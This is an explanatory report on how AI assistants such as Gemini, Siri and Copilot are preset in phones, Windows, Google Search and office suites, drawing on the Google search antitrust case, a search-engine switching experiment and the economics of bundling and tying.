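# Default placement of AI assistants in operating systems, search and office software

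## What a default AI assistant is and where the main ones sit

A default AI assistant is the assistant that a device or program opens unless the user changes a setting or installs another. On a recent Samsung Galaxy phone, for example, the user normally holds down the side button to open Gemini, Google's assistant, and then speaks or types a request, according to Samsung's *Use Gemini or Google Assistant on your Galaxy phone*. On many Android phones the same press used to open a different program, Google Assistant, which Google began withdrawing on 4 September 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (2026).

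Microsoft, Google and Apple have built assistants of this kind into Windows, Android, the iPhone, Google Search and the two best-known office suites, so people come across them while doing something else. The companies can also replace an assistant's model (the trained AI system that produces the answers) with a newer one through an ordinary update. People who used the old model then start using the new one, with the same habits and the permissions they had already granted. If AI becomes far more capable than it is now, this is one way it could reach a very large number of people who never went looking for it.

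iPhone owners have a little more say than Galaxy owners. Siri, Apple's assistant, works only after the owner turns it on, during setup or later, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. The rebuilt version, Siri AI, is a beta that the owner must opt into, and anyone who dislikes it can return to "Siri Classic" or turn Siri off. Still, the setup screen offers a choice between Siri and no Siri. It does not offer a choice between Siri and a competitor.

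### Default, preinstalled, bundled, tied

The word "default" has two senses. Google defines the "default digital assistant app" on an Android phone as the primary assistant on the device, which covers any app the owner has selected. In the other sense, the default is the assistant preset on the device. Someone who selects Meta AI in the settings, as Android Authority described, has a new default in Google's sense but is no longer using the preset. The preset is the sense that matters for influence over people who made no choice. For example, Gemini comes as the default assistant on Google's own Pixel phones from the Pixel 9 onward, according to Google's *Use Gemini, your AI assistant, on your Pixel phone*.

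A preinstalled app is already on a device when it is sold, but it can sit unopened for years. According to Microsoft's *Changes coming to the Copilot experience for Windows*, written for administrators, the Microsoft 365 app came with every Windows PC and gave people with work accounts a way to reach Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. They still had to click on the app to use it.

Bundling means selling products together, as Google has done since January 2025 by including Gemini in its business subscriptions to Workspace, the suite that contains Gmail and Docs. A firm that wants only the email therefore pays for the assistant too.

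Tying makes one product available only to people who also take another. Siri AI on an Apple Watch, for example, requires a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Apple (2026) gave this as its reason for withholding the feature from watches in the European Union, where iPhones do not have it either. Competition authorities usually worry about the reverse arrangement, in which customers who need one product must also accept a second one that they might have bought elsewhere.

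A standalone app is a chatbot that people reach by deliberately installing it or visiting its site. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the obvious case.

These distinctions matter because each arrangement calls for a different remedy. A choice screen, a prompt that makes users pick among rival products, can undo a preset but does nothing about a bundled price. When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026, it named three separate concerns: bundling, default settings, and limits on how well rival products can connect to Microsoft's.

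### Entry point, product and model

Between the press of a button and the answer lie three layers, and different companies can own them.

The *entry point* is the button, key, spoken phrase, search box or menu through which a user reaches an assistant. The *product* is the named assistant, such as Siri or Copilot, including its interface, its saved conversations and its permission to read the user's mail. The *model* is the underlying system that generates the answers.

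On a Pixel phone, Google owns the button, the assistant product and the model. On a Galaxy phone, Samsung makes the button and the settings menu that assigns it, while Google owns the product and the model. The iPhone is harder to classify because Apple owns the button and Siri, but bases its own models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology under an agreement the two companies announced jointly in January (Google, 2026). *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (Bhutani, 2026) describes the cloud model behind Siri AI as running on Gemini's technology without being the same as Gemini. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* quotes Apple's researchers, who call the result five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The iPhone's model supplier is therefore accurately listed as "Apple, with Google", though users can't tell from the name Siri that Google is involved.

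One layer can change while the others stay the same. When Google retired Google Assistant, it replaced the product but kept the phrase "Hey Google". Apple kept the Siri name and rebuilt the system underneath. A person who selects Meta AI on an Android phone changes both the product and the model but still presses the same button. To a user, all three changes can feel like the phone's assistant has been replaced, but Google decided on the first, Apple decided on the second, and the user decided only on the third.

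### The main placements in December 2026

The table sets out the main default assistants, with ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, at the bottom for comparison.

| Place | Assistant | How the user opens it | Who supplies the model | Can a user or administrator remove or replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Microsoft Copilot | Start menu or taskbar; a Copilot key on some keyboards | Mainly OpenAI; Microsoft began adding its own models in 2025 | Users can usually uninstall the app and can reassign the key; administrators can remove it by policy, under conditions |
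| Android | Gemini | Long press of the power or side button; "Hey Google" | Google | Users can select another assistant or none |
| iPhone | Siri, or Siri AI (beta) on newer models | Side button; "Siri" or "Hey Siri"; for Siri AI also a swipe down from the top of the screen, or the Siri app | Apple, with Google for Siri AI | Users can turn Siri off; in Japan they can give the side button to another voice app |
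| Google Search | AI Overviews (written summaries above the results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search) | Overviews appear on many ordinary searches; AI Mode has its own tab | Google | Users can pick the "Web" filter, which lists links, or go to another search engine |
| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, including Copilot Chat | Icons in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams; the Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Mainly OpenAI; Microsoft added Anthropic's models for some functions in September 2025 | Administrators can pin it, leave it unpinned or remove access |
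| Google Workspace | Gemini | Buttons and a side panel in Gmail, Docs and other apps | Google | Users can switch off the "smart features"; administrators can switch off Gemini |
| *Standalone* | ChatGPT | The user installs the app or visits the site | OpenAI | Users can delete the app |
| *Standalone* | Claude | The user installs the app or visits the site | Anthropic | Users can delete the app |

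The options in the last column take very different amounts of effort. On Windows, Windows Latest (2026) found that an ordinary user can search for Copilot in the Start menu and uninstall it from there. On some PCs with an older layout, Copilot is part of the operating system and the user can only switch it off, according to an answer on the Microsoft Q&A help forum.

In April 2026, Microsoft introduced a policy that lets employers uninstall the Copilot app from managed PCs. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) limits removal to PCs that also have the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, where the user did not install Copilot personally and nobody has launched it in the last 28 days. Office Watch's *Windows 11 Can Now Uninstall Copilot* noted that Microsoft's technical documentation gave the period as 14 days. Employees can reinstall the app afterwards, according to Petri's *New Windows 11 Policy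 to Let Admins Remove Microsoft Copilot Automatically*. Microsoft said it wanted a single Copilot app per device, so the policy is meant to remove the duplicate and leave the Microsoft 365 Copilot app in place, but Windows Latest reported that the matching registry setting removes both.

Android gives users the widest choice of default assistant, but the setting is also the easiest to get wrong. Google warns that deleting the Gemini app does not remove Gemini as the default. To do that, the user has to find a separate menu for default apps and select a rival or "None". Another menu controls what the power button does. Google is also phasing out Google Assistant, the one replacement that many people already knew. By late September, Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could no longer find the option to switch back to it on phones from three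 different makers.

The default assistant on an iPhone depends on the model and the country. When Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI in June, it limited the assistant to the iPhone 15 Pro and later models and to English at first. It left out China and, on iPhones and iPads, the European Union, where iPhone users still have the old Siri. Apple blames the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places duties on large platforms. Apple argues that, as regulators read the law, it would have to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps. In Japan, Apple changed iOS to comply with a new competition law, and according to its *Changes to iOS in Japan*, users there can now set the side button to launch another company's voice app.

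### Borderline cases

Some assistants sit in a browser sidebar. Microsoft Edge shows a Copilot icon on its toolbar, which the user can switch off, as an answer on Microsoft Q&A explains. Google Chrome has a Gemini icon that the user can also remove. Both are default assistants because the browser opens that assistant and no other until somebody changes a setting. Each reaches only the people who use its browser. Edge comes with Windows, so an Edge user may have chosen neither the browser nor the assistant. A Windows user who downloaded Chrome chose the browser, and Gemini came with it.

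Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is bundled with business subscriptions at no extra charge. Whether it is also a default depends on the customer's IT administrator. If the administrator pins Copilot Chat, it appears in Outlook and Teams. Otherwise, employees can still get it from the app store unless the administrator blocks that too. The definition refers to "the user" changing a setting, but here the administrator can change Microsoft's preset and the employee gets the result. Evidence about how individuals respond to defaults may not apply to buyers who read licence terms as part of their job.

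**ChatGPT inside Siri.** Apple lets iPhone owners connect OpenAI's ChatGPT to Siri as an extension. ChatGPT is not the default, because the owner has to set the extension up and Siri handles requests first. Under the older Siri, an owner can let requests pass to ChatGPT without confirming each one. Siri AI moves ChatGPT further from default status, because the owner must ask for it every time, according to the ChatGPT page of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. In a test version of iOS 27, 9to5Mac found that a user could pick ChatGPT inside the Siri app but that the app switched back to Siri when reopened, possibly because of a bug.

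The ChatGPT extension works without an account, but only people who sign in can save requests to their ChatGPT history, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*. OpenAI answers everyone else's requests without building a lasting record of who asked. Apple may widen the arrangement, since iOS 27 contains code that would let Claude appear in Siri the way ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). The code doesn't guarantee that Apple will release the feature.

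Many people open ChatGPT for every question and would call it their default, but under the definition it is a standalone app because nobody preset it. It still resembles a preset assistant in one way, because OpenAI can replace the model behind it, as Google can with Gemini, and users' habits carry over to the new model. But OpenAI had to win its habitual users first, and it reaches them through an icon on a phone that Apple or Google controls.

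### How lasting, and how concentrated

A company holds a *default position* when it has lasting control of an entry point that many people use, whichever model runs behind it. Owning a default assistant is not enough, because the assistant can be preset on a billion devices and go mostly unused, or a regulator can require within a few years that competing assistants be allowed to use the button that opens it.

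The first question is how long these positions last, and the answer may well differ by layer. Google Assistant is disappearing from phones, but Google still controls the "Hey Google" phrase, so a company can keep a position long after the product that filled it is gone.

The second issue is how concentrated default assistants are, both among themselves and compared with standalone apps. The answer again depends on whether one counts operating systems or the technology inside the models. Outside China, Apple and Google control the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, and therefore most of the settings that determine what a button opens. Both companies' models use Google technology.

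## How much defaults steer users: the evidence from web search

A default placement is valuable only if people tend to use the default. There is little direct evidence about whether they do so with AI assistants, but much more about search engines, which browsers and phones have long preset. Some of it comes from a ten-week court trial in the United States over Google's search defaults, and some from a later study in which economists paid people to change their search engine and recorded what they did next.

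### Why people stay with a preset

In *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over Google's search defaults, Judge Amit Mehta found that "many users do not know that there is a default search engine", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Other users know about the setting but would have to hunt for the right menu or download another app to switch. The court called this "choice friction" and considered it a particular problem on phones.

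Users may also keep a default out of inattention. They would prefer another search engine and could switch in a minute, but never get round to it. Someone who knows little about search engines may treat the preset as advice, assuming that Apple wouldn't have picked a bad one. Many people keep the default because they like it. If everyone did, the setting would do no harm, and a company would gain very little from having its search engine as the default.

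Usage figures can't distinguish these reasons, since in every case the user searches with the preset engine. The reasons lead to different behavior only when something changes. Telling people about the setting helps those who didn't know about it. Making everyone choose addresses both effort and inattention, but doesn't change people's opinions of the two products. Presetting a different engine switches everyone except those who care enough to change it back.

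### What the court found about Google's defaults

Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the only preset search engine. These contracts covered the search boxes and other access points used for about half of all US queries. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, which also default to Google. The payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other search costs combined. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022.

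Google received close to 90% of US queries in 2020. Those two groups make up only about 70 of every 100 queries, so even if Google received all of them, it must also have received at least 20 of the other 30. That is hard to explain unless many people wanted Google, or were at least used to it.

The size of the payments suggests that Google expected the defaults to bring in searches it would otherwise lose. It doesn't show how many, because Google was sharing revenue and so also paid for searches by people who would have used Google anyway. The court also found that the payments benefited Google in another way, by giving Apple a reason not to launch its own search engine.

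Bing, Microsoft's search engine, does far better on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, than on Chrome. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's share among US desktop users at 98.7% on Chrome and 22.4% on Edge. This gap does not by itself measure the effect of the default, because the two browsers have different users. Edge comes with Windows, and people who strongly prefer Google can download Chrome. Suppose 100 people buy Windows PCs, 70 of them install Chrome because they want Google, and 23 of the 30 who stay on Edge use Bing. Bing then has 77% of Edge users but only 23% of the buyers, and some of those 23 may use it because they prefer it.

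Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* quoted the law and economics scholar Geoffrey Manne, who defended Google by pointing out that it has 80% of searches across all Windows devices even though Edge and Bing are the presets. Manne took this as proof that people go out of their way to use Google. But many of them downloaded Chrome, which has Google Search as its default, so the 80% includes people who wanted the browser and never thought about search engines.

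### From queries to the next contract

The court was also concerned about how defaults affect competitors over time. Each query leaves a record of which result the user clicked, how long they stayed on the results page and whether they returned to it. A search engine uses these records to interpret misspelled queries, decide which sites to index and rank the results. Better results attract more users, which attracts more advertising. The advertising revenue pays for further default contracts, which bring in more queries.

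Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. The U.S. Department of Justice also points to Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive. Neeva raised money, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself, but it could not get efficient distribution and closed within four years of launching.

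Google also has an advantage when the contracts come up for renewal. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the government, applies a standard argument from economics. A newcomer that won the default would compete with Google for users and advertisers, which would reduce both companies' profits. If Google shuts the newcomer out, it keeps a monopolist's profit. The default is therefore worth more to Google than to the newcomer, so Google can outbid it. In the formal model in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024), defaults can also significantly affect competition because search algorithms improve with use.

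The importance of the data is less clear. Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how much the results improved as more people searched for them. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing users click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulation, sharing that data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, and it covers only the benefit of query and click data, not the large fixed costs of running a search engine. If the estimate is about right, the money in the loop probably matters more than the data.

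### Paying people to switch search engines

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment in the spring of 2024 with Americans recruited through Prolific, an online survey panel. Of the 2,354 people who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, 1,461 met the conditions for the analysis and kept the extension for two months. Nearly all of them used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

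| Group | People analysed | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches while they paid | Bing's share near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted as default and helped them set it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Changed default | 136 | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73% | About 40% |
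| Paid trial | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 60% | 22% |

For some people in the paid trial, the extension also reversed the order of Bing's results or removed its advertisements. The shares in the table exclude these people.

Asking people to choose had almost no effect. Only 1.2% of the Google users in the active choice group switched to Bing. Everyone in the group had to decide, and the researchers walked them through the settings, so neither inattention nor effort can explain why the rest stayed with Google.

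The paid trial suggests that many Google users preferred it partly because they hadn't used Bing. Of the people who took $10 to try Bing, 33% kept using it when they had to choose again without payment. People who accept money to try Bing may like it more than most to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the whole groups, which the researchers assigned at random. Two months after the experiment began, Bing had 22% of searches in the paid trial group and 2.5% in the active choice group. In a follow-up survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

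The changed default group shows the effect of inertia. Nobody asked these people to choose again after the two days, and Bing's share fell to 50% after a week and 44% after two weeks before settling at around 40%. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. The gap between this group's 40% and the paid trial's 22% somewhat overstates inertia, because more people accepted the two-day offer (81%) than the two-week offer at the same $10 (58%).

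The paper's statistical model allows for such differences. In it, an estimated 34% of people never reconsider their default, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 41%. The estimated cost of switching is negligible, at less than half a cent per two weeks. On a desktop browser, people seem to stay with a default they don't prefer mainly because they don't think about it. The experiment provides little evidence about people who don't know the setting exists, since the researchers showed everyone outside the control group how to change it. It also can't isolate the effect of people taking a preset as advice, which the model would count as a belief about quality.

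A smaller experiment involved 65 Bing users. Of those asked to choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google. Most Bing users were apparently not using a search engine they disliked, which supports the view that the difference between Edge and Chrome comes largely from who uses each browser. Two-thirds of the Bing users gave Microsoft's reward points as a reason for using Bing, although people who take paid surveys may care about such points more than most.

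### How much of Google's share is preference

Writing for Google, Mulholland (2026) answers the court in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that "people use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to". In its appeal, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Google adds that its deals also earned the two companies the most advertising revenue. Apple therefore had both quality and payment as reasons to choose Google, so its choice doesn't show how much quality mattered.

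The experiment supports a good part of Google's answer. Allcott and colleagues simulated a market in which all users pay attention, know how good Google and Bing are, and face no switching costs. Google's share of US desktop users fell from 88.9% to 75.8%, which is still a comfortable lead. Correcting only users' beliefs about quality lowered Google's share to 79.7%. Removing only inattention and switching costs raised it slightly, to 89.1%, because more Edge users moved to Google than Chrome users moved to Bing.

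In the paper's simulation of Bing as the default on every browser, Google's share fell by almost 39 percentage points, to 50.1%, even though neither product had changed. Users were also worse off by about $73 each per year, since many who strongly preferred Google never switched back. A company can therefore have the product that most people prefer and still owe much of its lead to being the default in place of a rival.

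All of this evidence comes from desktop browsers. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than US adults overall, and they did not sign up on employer-managed computers. The authors warn that switching may be harder on phones and in the search bars built into Windows, Android and iOS, which are closer to the entry points for AI assistants. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes the design of an experiment that would fill part of this gap. Nine of its fifteen conditions are on iPhones, where a small automated script can change the participant's default search engine. The team was still collecting data when the paper was written.

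### A small model of default share

Suppose a share *s* of users keeps whatever default they are given. Everyone else chooses freely, and a share *p* of them prefers product A. A's market share is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*p* if A is the default and (1 − *s*)*p* if a competitor is.

If 60% of users never change the default (*s* = 0.6) and 70% of the rest choose A (*p* = 0.7), then A gets 88% of users when it is the default, which is the 60% plus 70% of the other 40%. Without the default it gets only 28%. The difference is always *s*, here 60 percentage points, however good A is. Anyone who saw only the 88% might well conclude that A had won on quality, and most users who choose freely do prefer A.

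Allcott and colleagues' model has the same basic form, with *s* at 0.34, but *p* also depends on the default. Among Chrome users who choose freely, about 97% pick Google if they have never used Bing, and about 82% would pick it if they knew Bing well. Google's share is therefore 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.97, or 98%, when it is the default and 0.66 × 0.82, or 54%, when Bing is. Of the 44-point difference, 34 points come from people who never change the default and about 10 from people who would choose Bing only if they knew it well.

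The assumption that *s* is fixed is less realistic, because people who put up with a slightly worse default may leave a terrible one. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> be the share of users who stay put when A is the default, and *s*<sub>B</sub> the share who stay put when its competitor B is. If people who stay put have the same tastes as everyone else, being the default instead of B raises A's share of users by *s*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*) + *s*<sub>B</sub>*p*. The first term is the people who would prefer B but stay with A, and the second is the people who would prefer A but stay with B.

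| Case | *p* | *s*<sub>A</sub> | *s*<sub>B</sub> | A's share as default | A's share when B is default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most prefer A; people stay regardless of quality | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 88% | 28% |
| Most prefer A; people tend to leave a worse default | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 88% | 56% |
| Most prefer B; people stay regardless of quality | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 72% | 12% |
| Most prefer B; people tend to leave a worse default | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 44% | 12% |

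When people react to quality, the better product still gets 88% of the market as the default, but losing the default lowers its share by 32 points, instead of the 60 it would lose if people stayed regardless. The weaker product's share as the default falls from 72% if people stay regardless to less than half if they tend to leave a worse default. Even then, being the default raises its share by 32 points, so it remains well worth paying for.

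Search users don't seem to react much to quality. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results, people rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of 9 points. It also comes from people who had just made an active choice, and those who never think about their search engine would presumably react even less.

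### What carries over to AI assistants

Users notice some of an assistant's failures more easily than a badly ordered page of links. They soon find out if it sets the wrong alarm or writes code that doesn't run. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, is consistent with this. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of respondents but had 33% of coding tasks, where users can test the results. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to spot if it reads well. Users may therefore be more likely to keep the default assistant for the quick questions they used to type into a search engine than for work they can check.

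People who use assistants are also more likely to use several than people who use search engines. Regular use of competing products, called multi-homing, was rare in the search experiment, where only 6.6% of users did more than a tenth of their searches on a non-default engine. The researchers had screened out people with mixed habits, so the true figure is probably higher. In Zou's survey, four in five people had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that users routinely keep two or three chat platforms, and described this as a sign of low switching costs.

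When people use more than one assistant (multi-homing), the small model applies better to requests than to people. Someone might ask the phone's preset assistant about the weather but use ChatGPT for help with a difficult letter. The default would then handle most of that person's quick requests but few of the important ones.

One effect that Allcott and colleagues found is weaker for AI assistants. Google's default helped Google partly by keeping people from ever trying Bing, but most people in Zou's survey had already tried a second assistant, and 99% had heard of ChatGPT. Microsoft's Copilot comes with Windows, and 35% of respondents had used it in the past month, but it was the main assistant for only 4%. Preinstalling an assistant can evidently get people to try it without making them rely on it. However, Zou recruited people from an online panel who already knew and used AI assistants,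 and who may seek out new software more than most. The survey is therefore less informative about people who only use the assistant that came with their phone.

Memory, by contrast, discourages switching. Participants in the experiment lost almost nothing by switching search engines, but an assistant can build up information about its user over time, and a new one starts without it. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), some people stayed with a model because it already had their context. One of them used Gemini for hobbies and didn't want to train a replacement, saying "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". This favours whichever assistant a person happened to use first. For many people that was ChatGPT, which they chose themselves, but for someone who starts now it may be the one that opens with their phone's side button.

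Zou describes Gemini as a "settled default" because its main users were the least likely to spread their tasks across platforms (38%, compared with 51% of Claude's). Zou uses "default" loosely, since the survey doesn't establish whether these people chose Gemini or had it because it came with their phone. Zou also leaves open how much of people's use is explained by habit rather than a good fit with the task.

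No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed which assistant people's devices open and tracked what they did afterward. The economists who filed in support of the government argue that new AI companies will need the same defaults, browser placement and preinstallation that Google's payments closed to other search engines. That is a reasonable inference from search, but nobody has measured how many people keep a preset assistant when they would prefer another. The closest figure is the 34% from desktop search. It could be too high for assistants, because people compare them more, or too low, because switching is harder on a phone and an assistant's memory gives people a reason to stay.

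## Assistants bundled into office software

Office workers often have no say over which assistant their software opens. The employer buys the licences and an administrator decides which buttons appear, so one administrator can add Copilot to Outlook for several thousand people. Sometimes one buyer acts for a whole sector. Jisc, a technology body for British universities and colleges, works with a purchasing consortium to manage Microsoft's education agreement for the UK education sector.

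People in the search experiment mostly kept a default because they didn't think about it, whereas a purchasing department thinks about its software at least when the contract comes up for renewal. In the public sector, renewals may be infrequent. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) that competes with Copilot wrote to the CMA about its Microsoft investigation and said that Microsoft's enterprise agreements typically run for at least three years.

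Employers have reason to stay with the assistant they already license, because a second one means another contract, another security review and more training. They also recommend their choice to staff. The University of St Andrews' *How Copilot uses your data* (2025) tells users to look for a green shield in Copilot, which shows that the university's data protection applies, and contrasts this with free versions of ChatGPT. A lecturer who prefers ChatGPT would have to weigh that preference against the university's guidance.

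### Competing with a price of zero

Suppose a firm pays $30 a month per employee for an office suite. The suite's own assistant is worth $8 a month per employee to the firm, and a rival's assistant is worth $12. Each costs its maker $5 a month to run, and each employee needs only one. The firm should end up with the rival's assistant, which is worth more and costs the same to run, but whether it does depends on how the suite's owner sells its own.

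| How the owner sells its assistant | Price of the suite | What the firm saves by declining the assistant | Most the firm would pay the rival | Rival's margin after its $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, for $5 | $30 | $5 | $9 | $4 |
| Included at no extra charge | $30 | $0 | $4 | −$1 |
| Included, with a price rise and no cheaper plan | $35 | $0 | $4 | −$1 |
| Included, with a cheaper plan that leaves it out | $35 or $30 | $5 | $9 | $4 |

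When the owner sells the assistant separately, the firm would gain $3 per employee per month from buying it ($8 of value for $5). It would therefore pay up to $9 for the rival's assistant, which is worth $12 and would leave it with the same gain. When the owner's assistant comes with the suite, the firm already has $8 of value and would pay only the $4 difference for the rival's. The rival's running cost is $5, so it can cover that cost only if its assistant is worth at least $5 more than the bundled one. For a firm with 1,000 employees, the rival would have to spend $5,000 a month to provide $4,000 of extra value.

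Raising the price of the suite to $35 leaves the firm buying it worse off but does not affect the rival, because the firm pays the extra $5 whether or not anyone uses the assistant. A cheaper plan without the assistant helps the rival, provided customers know about it. Competition depends most on whether customers save money by declining the assistant.

An assistant at no extra charge is a good deal for the customer firm in the short run. The suite's owner loses $5 per employee, so it needs a reason to offer one. Economists were long sceptical that the reason could be anticompetitive. A monopolist can already charge as much as customers will pay for the suite, and if another company's better assistant makes the suite more useful, the monopolist can raise the suite's price. Forcing a worse assistant on customers seems to give up that extra revenue.

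The economist Michael Whinston showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) that this argument can fail if the rival needs many customers to cover its fixed costs. A monopolist that commits to selling only the bundle loses a sale of its main product whenever a customer buys the second one elsewhere, so it prices the bundle low. The rival expects this, sees that it won't sell enough to cover those costs, and leaves or never enters. The monopolist can then charge more. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, because if the rival stays anyway, the monopolist would usually earn more by selling the products separately.

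Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman described a different motive in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002). In their model, a company that starts with a complementary product can later enter the monopolist's main market. For example, an assistant maker might use its early sales to fund a full replacement for the office suite. Tying prevents this by taking away those early sales. The monopolist can afford to lose money on the assistant because this protects its profits on the suite.

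Whinston's mechanism fits the largest AI companies poorly. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users early in 2026, and losing Microsoft's office customers would not put OpenAI out of business. A small company that sells only workplace assistants is more exposed. Carlton and Waldman's mechanism seems more plausible here, because AI tools have begun to do what office programs do. *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that Microsoft's position is not secure and names AI products for writing, spreadsheets, slides and email that could disrupt the existing suites. Those products also give Microsoft a motive to protect its position, but they do not prove that it has acted on that motive.

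Bundling can also save money. In its response to the CMA, Microsoft (2026) argued that small businesses and public bodies rationally prefer the convenience and lower cost of one supplier. In the example above, if dealing with a second supplier costs the firm $4 per employee, the rival loses its whole advantage. One partial test is to compare the price of the suite with and without the assistant. If the price difference at least covers the cost of running the assistant, an equally efficient rival can compete for customers who decline the assistant.

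### How Copilot and Gemini got into the suites

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions from January 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that subscribers paid nothing extra until their renewal date, when Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they opted out. In Britain, an annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot. The "Classic" plan without it costs £59.99, but Microsoft stopped offering it to new customers. Existing subscribers who knew about Classic could save £25 a year by declining Copilot and spend it on another assistant, but this option wasn't available to people who signed up later, and some existing subscribers may not have known about it.

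Microsoft offers employers two levels of Copilot. Copilot Chat, which answers from the web, is included with the great majority of Microsoft's enterprise licences. Holmes and McLaughlin write in *How Microsoft Escaped the AI Margin Squeeze; An FDE Boom* that Copilot Chat offers features like ChatGPT's for free and charges for more advanced ones by use. The full Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft launched for businesses in 2023 at $30 per user per month, can also draw on the employee's email and meetings.

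Microsoft told the CMA that Copilot is an "optional paid add-on". The anonymous provider wrote that Microsoft gives Copilot away to almost everyone and uses the free version to draw customers to the paid one. Microsoft was referring to the $30 licence, which an employer can decline, and the provider to Copilot Chat, which comes with the licences an employer already has.

Microsoft has since bundled the paid version too. The Microsoft 365 E7 plan, on sale since 1 May 2026 at $99 per user per month, combines Copilot with identity and security products and Agent 365, a tool for managing AI agents, according to IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*. A firm that wants the security products may save much less than $30 by leaving Copilot out, depending on how Microsoft prices the rest. In the same announcement, Microsoft introduced Copilot Cowork, which carries out whole tasks and is built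 on Anthropic's Claude Cowork (Kahn, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*). A company can therefore sell through Microsoft's bundle while competing with it.

Google used to sell Gemini as an add-on to Workspace. A customer on the Business Standard plan paid $32 per user per month, $12 for the suite and $20 for Gemini. In January 2025, Google bundled the two for $14, which was $2 more than the suite alone had cost. Customers who switch Gemini off still pay the extra $2.

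Google's bundle puts rival assistant makers in the same position as Microsoft's does, but it affects fewer customers. The research firm Gartner estimates that Microsoft 365 accounts for 77% of cloud-based office software for enterprises, a figure the anonymous provider cited to the CMA. An assistant maker could still sell to most large firms if it lost every Workspace customer, but not if it lost every Microsoft customer.

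### Access to mail, files and permissions

Besides its price advantage, a bundled assistant can draw on data an organisation already stores in its office software. Microsoft describes Copilot as a system that coordinates language models, the office apps and Microsoft Graph, which holds an organisation's emails, chats and documents. If a manager asks what the team agreed with a supplier last week, Copilot can search this material, give the relevant passages to the model and show the answer in the app, without anyone uploading a file. It can use only what the manager already has permission to open.

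An outside assistant needs a connector, software that lets it read the firm's files once an administrator has approved the connection. Some connectors copy files at intervals instead of looking them up each time. In a comparison of Copilot with other AI tools, Microsoft (2026) noted that when ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise use such connectors, they follow the permissions in SharePoint (Microsoft's file store) as they stood at the last copy. If the connector last ran at eleven and an administrator removes someone's access to a file at noon, the assistant may still use that file to answer the person's questions until the connector runs again.

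Microsoft also reported that some outside tools summarised files despite its data-loss-prevention rules, which let a firm block the use of sensitive documents. Microsoft chose the tests, and the rules are part of its own software, so Copilot was likely to do well. A security team could still reasonably treat the result as a reason to prefer Copilot. Part of Copilot's advantage comes from better data protection, and part may come from Microsoft's control over what outside tools can connect to.

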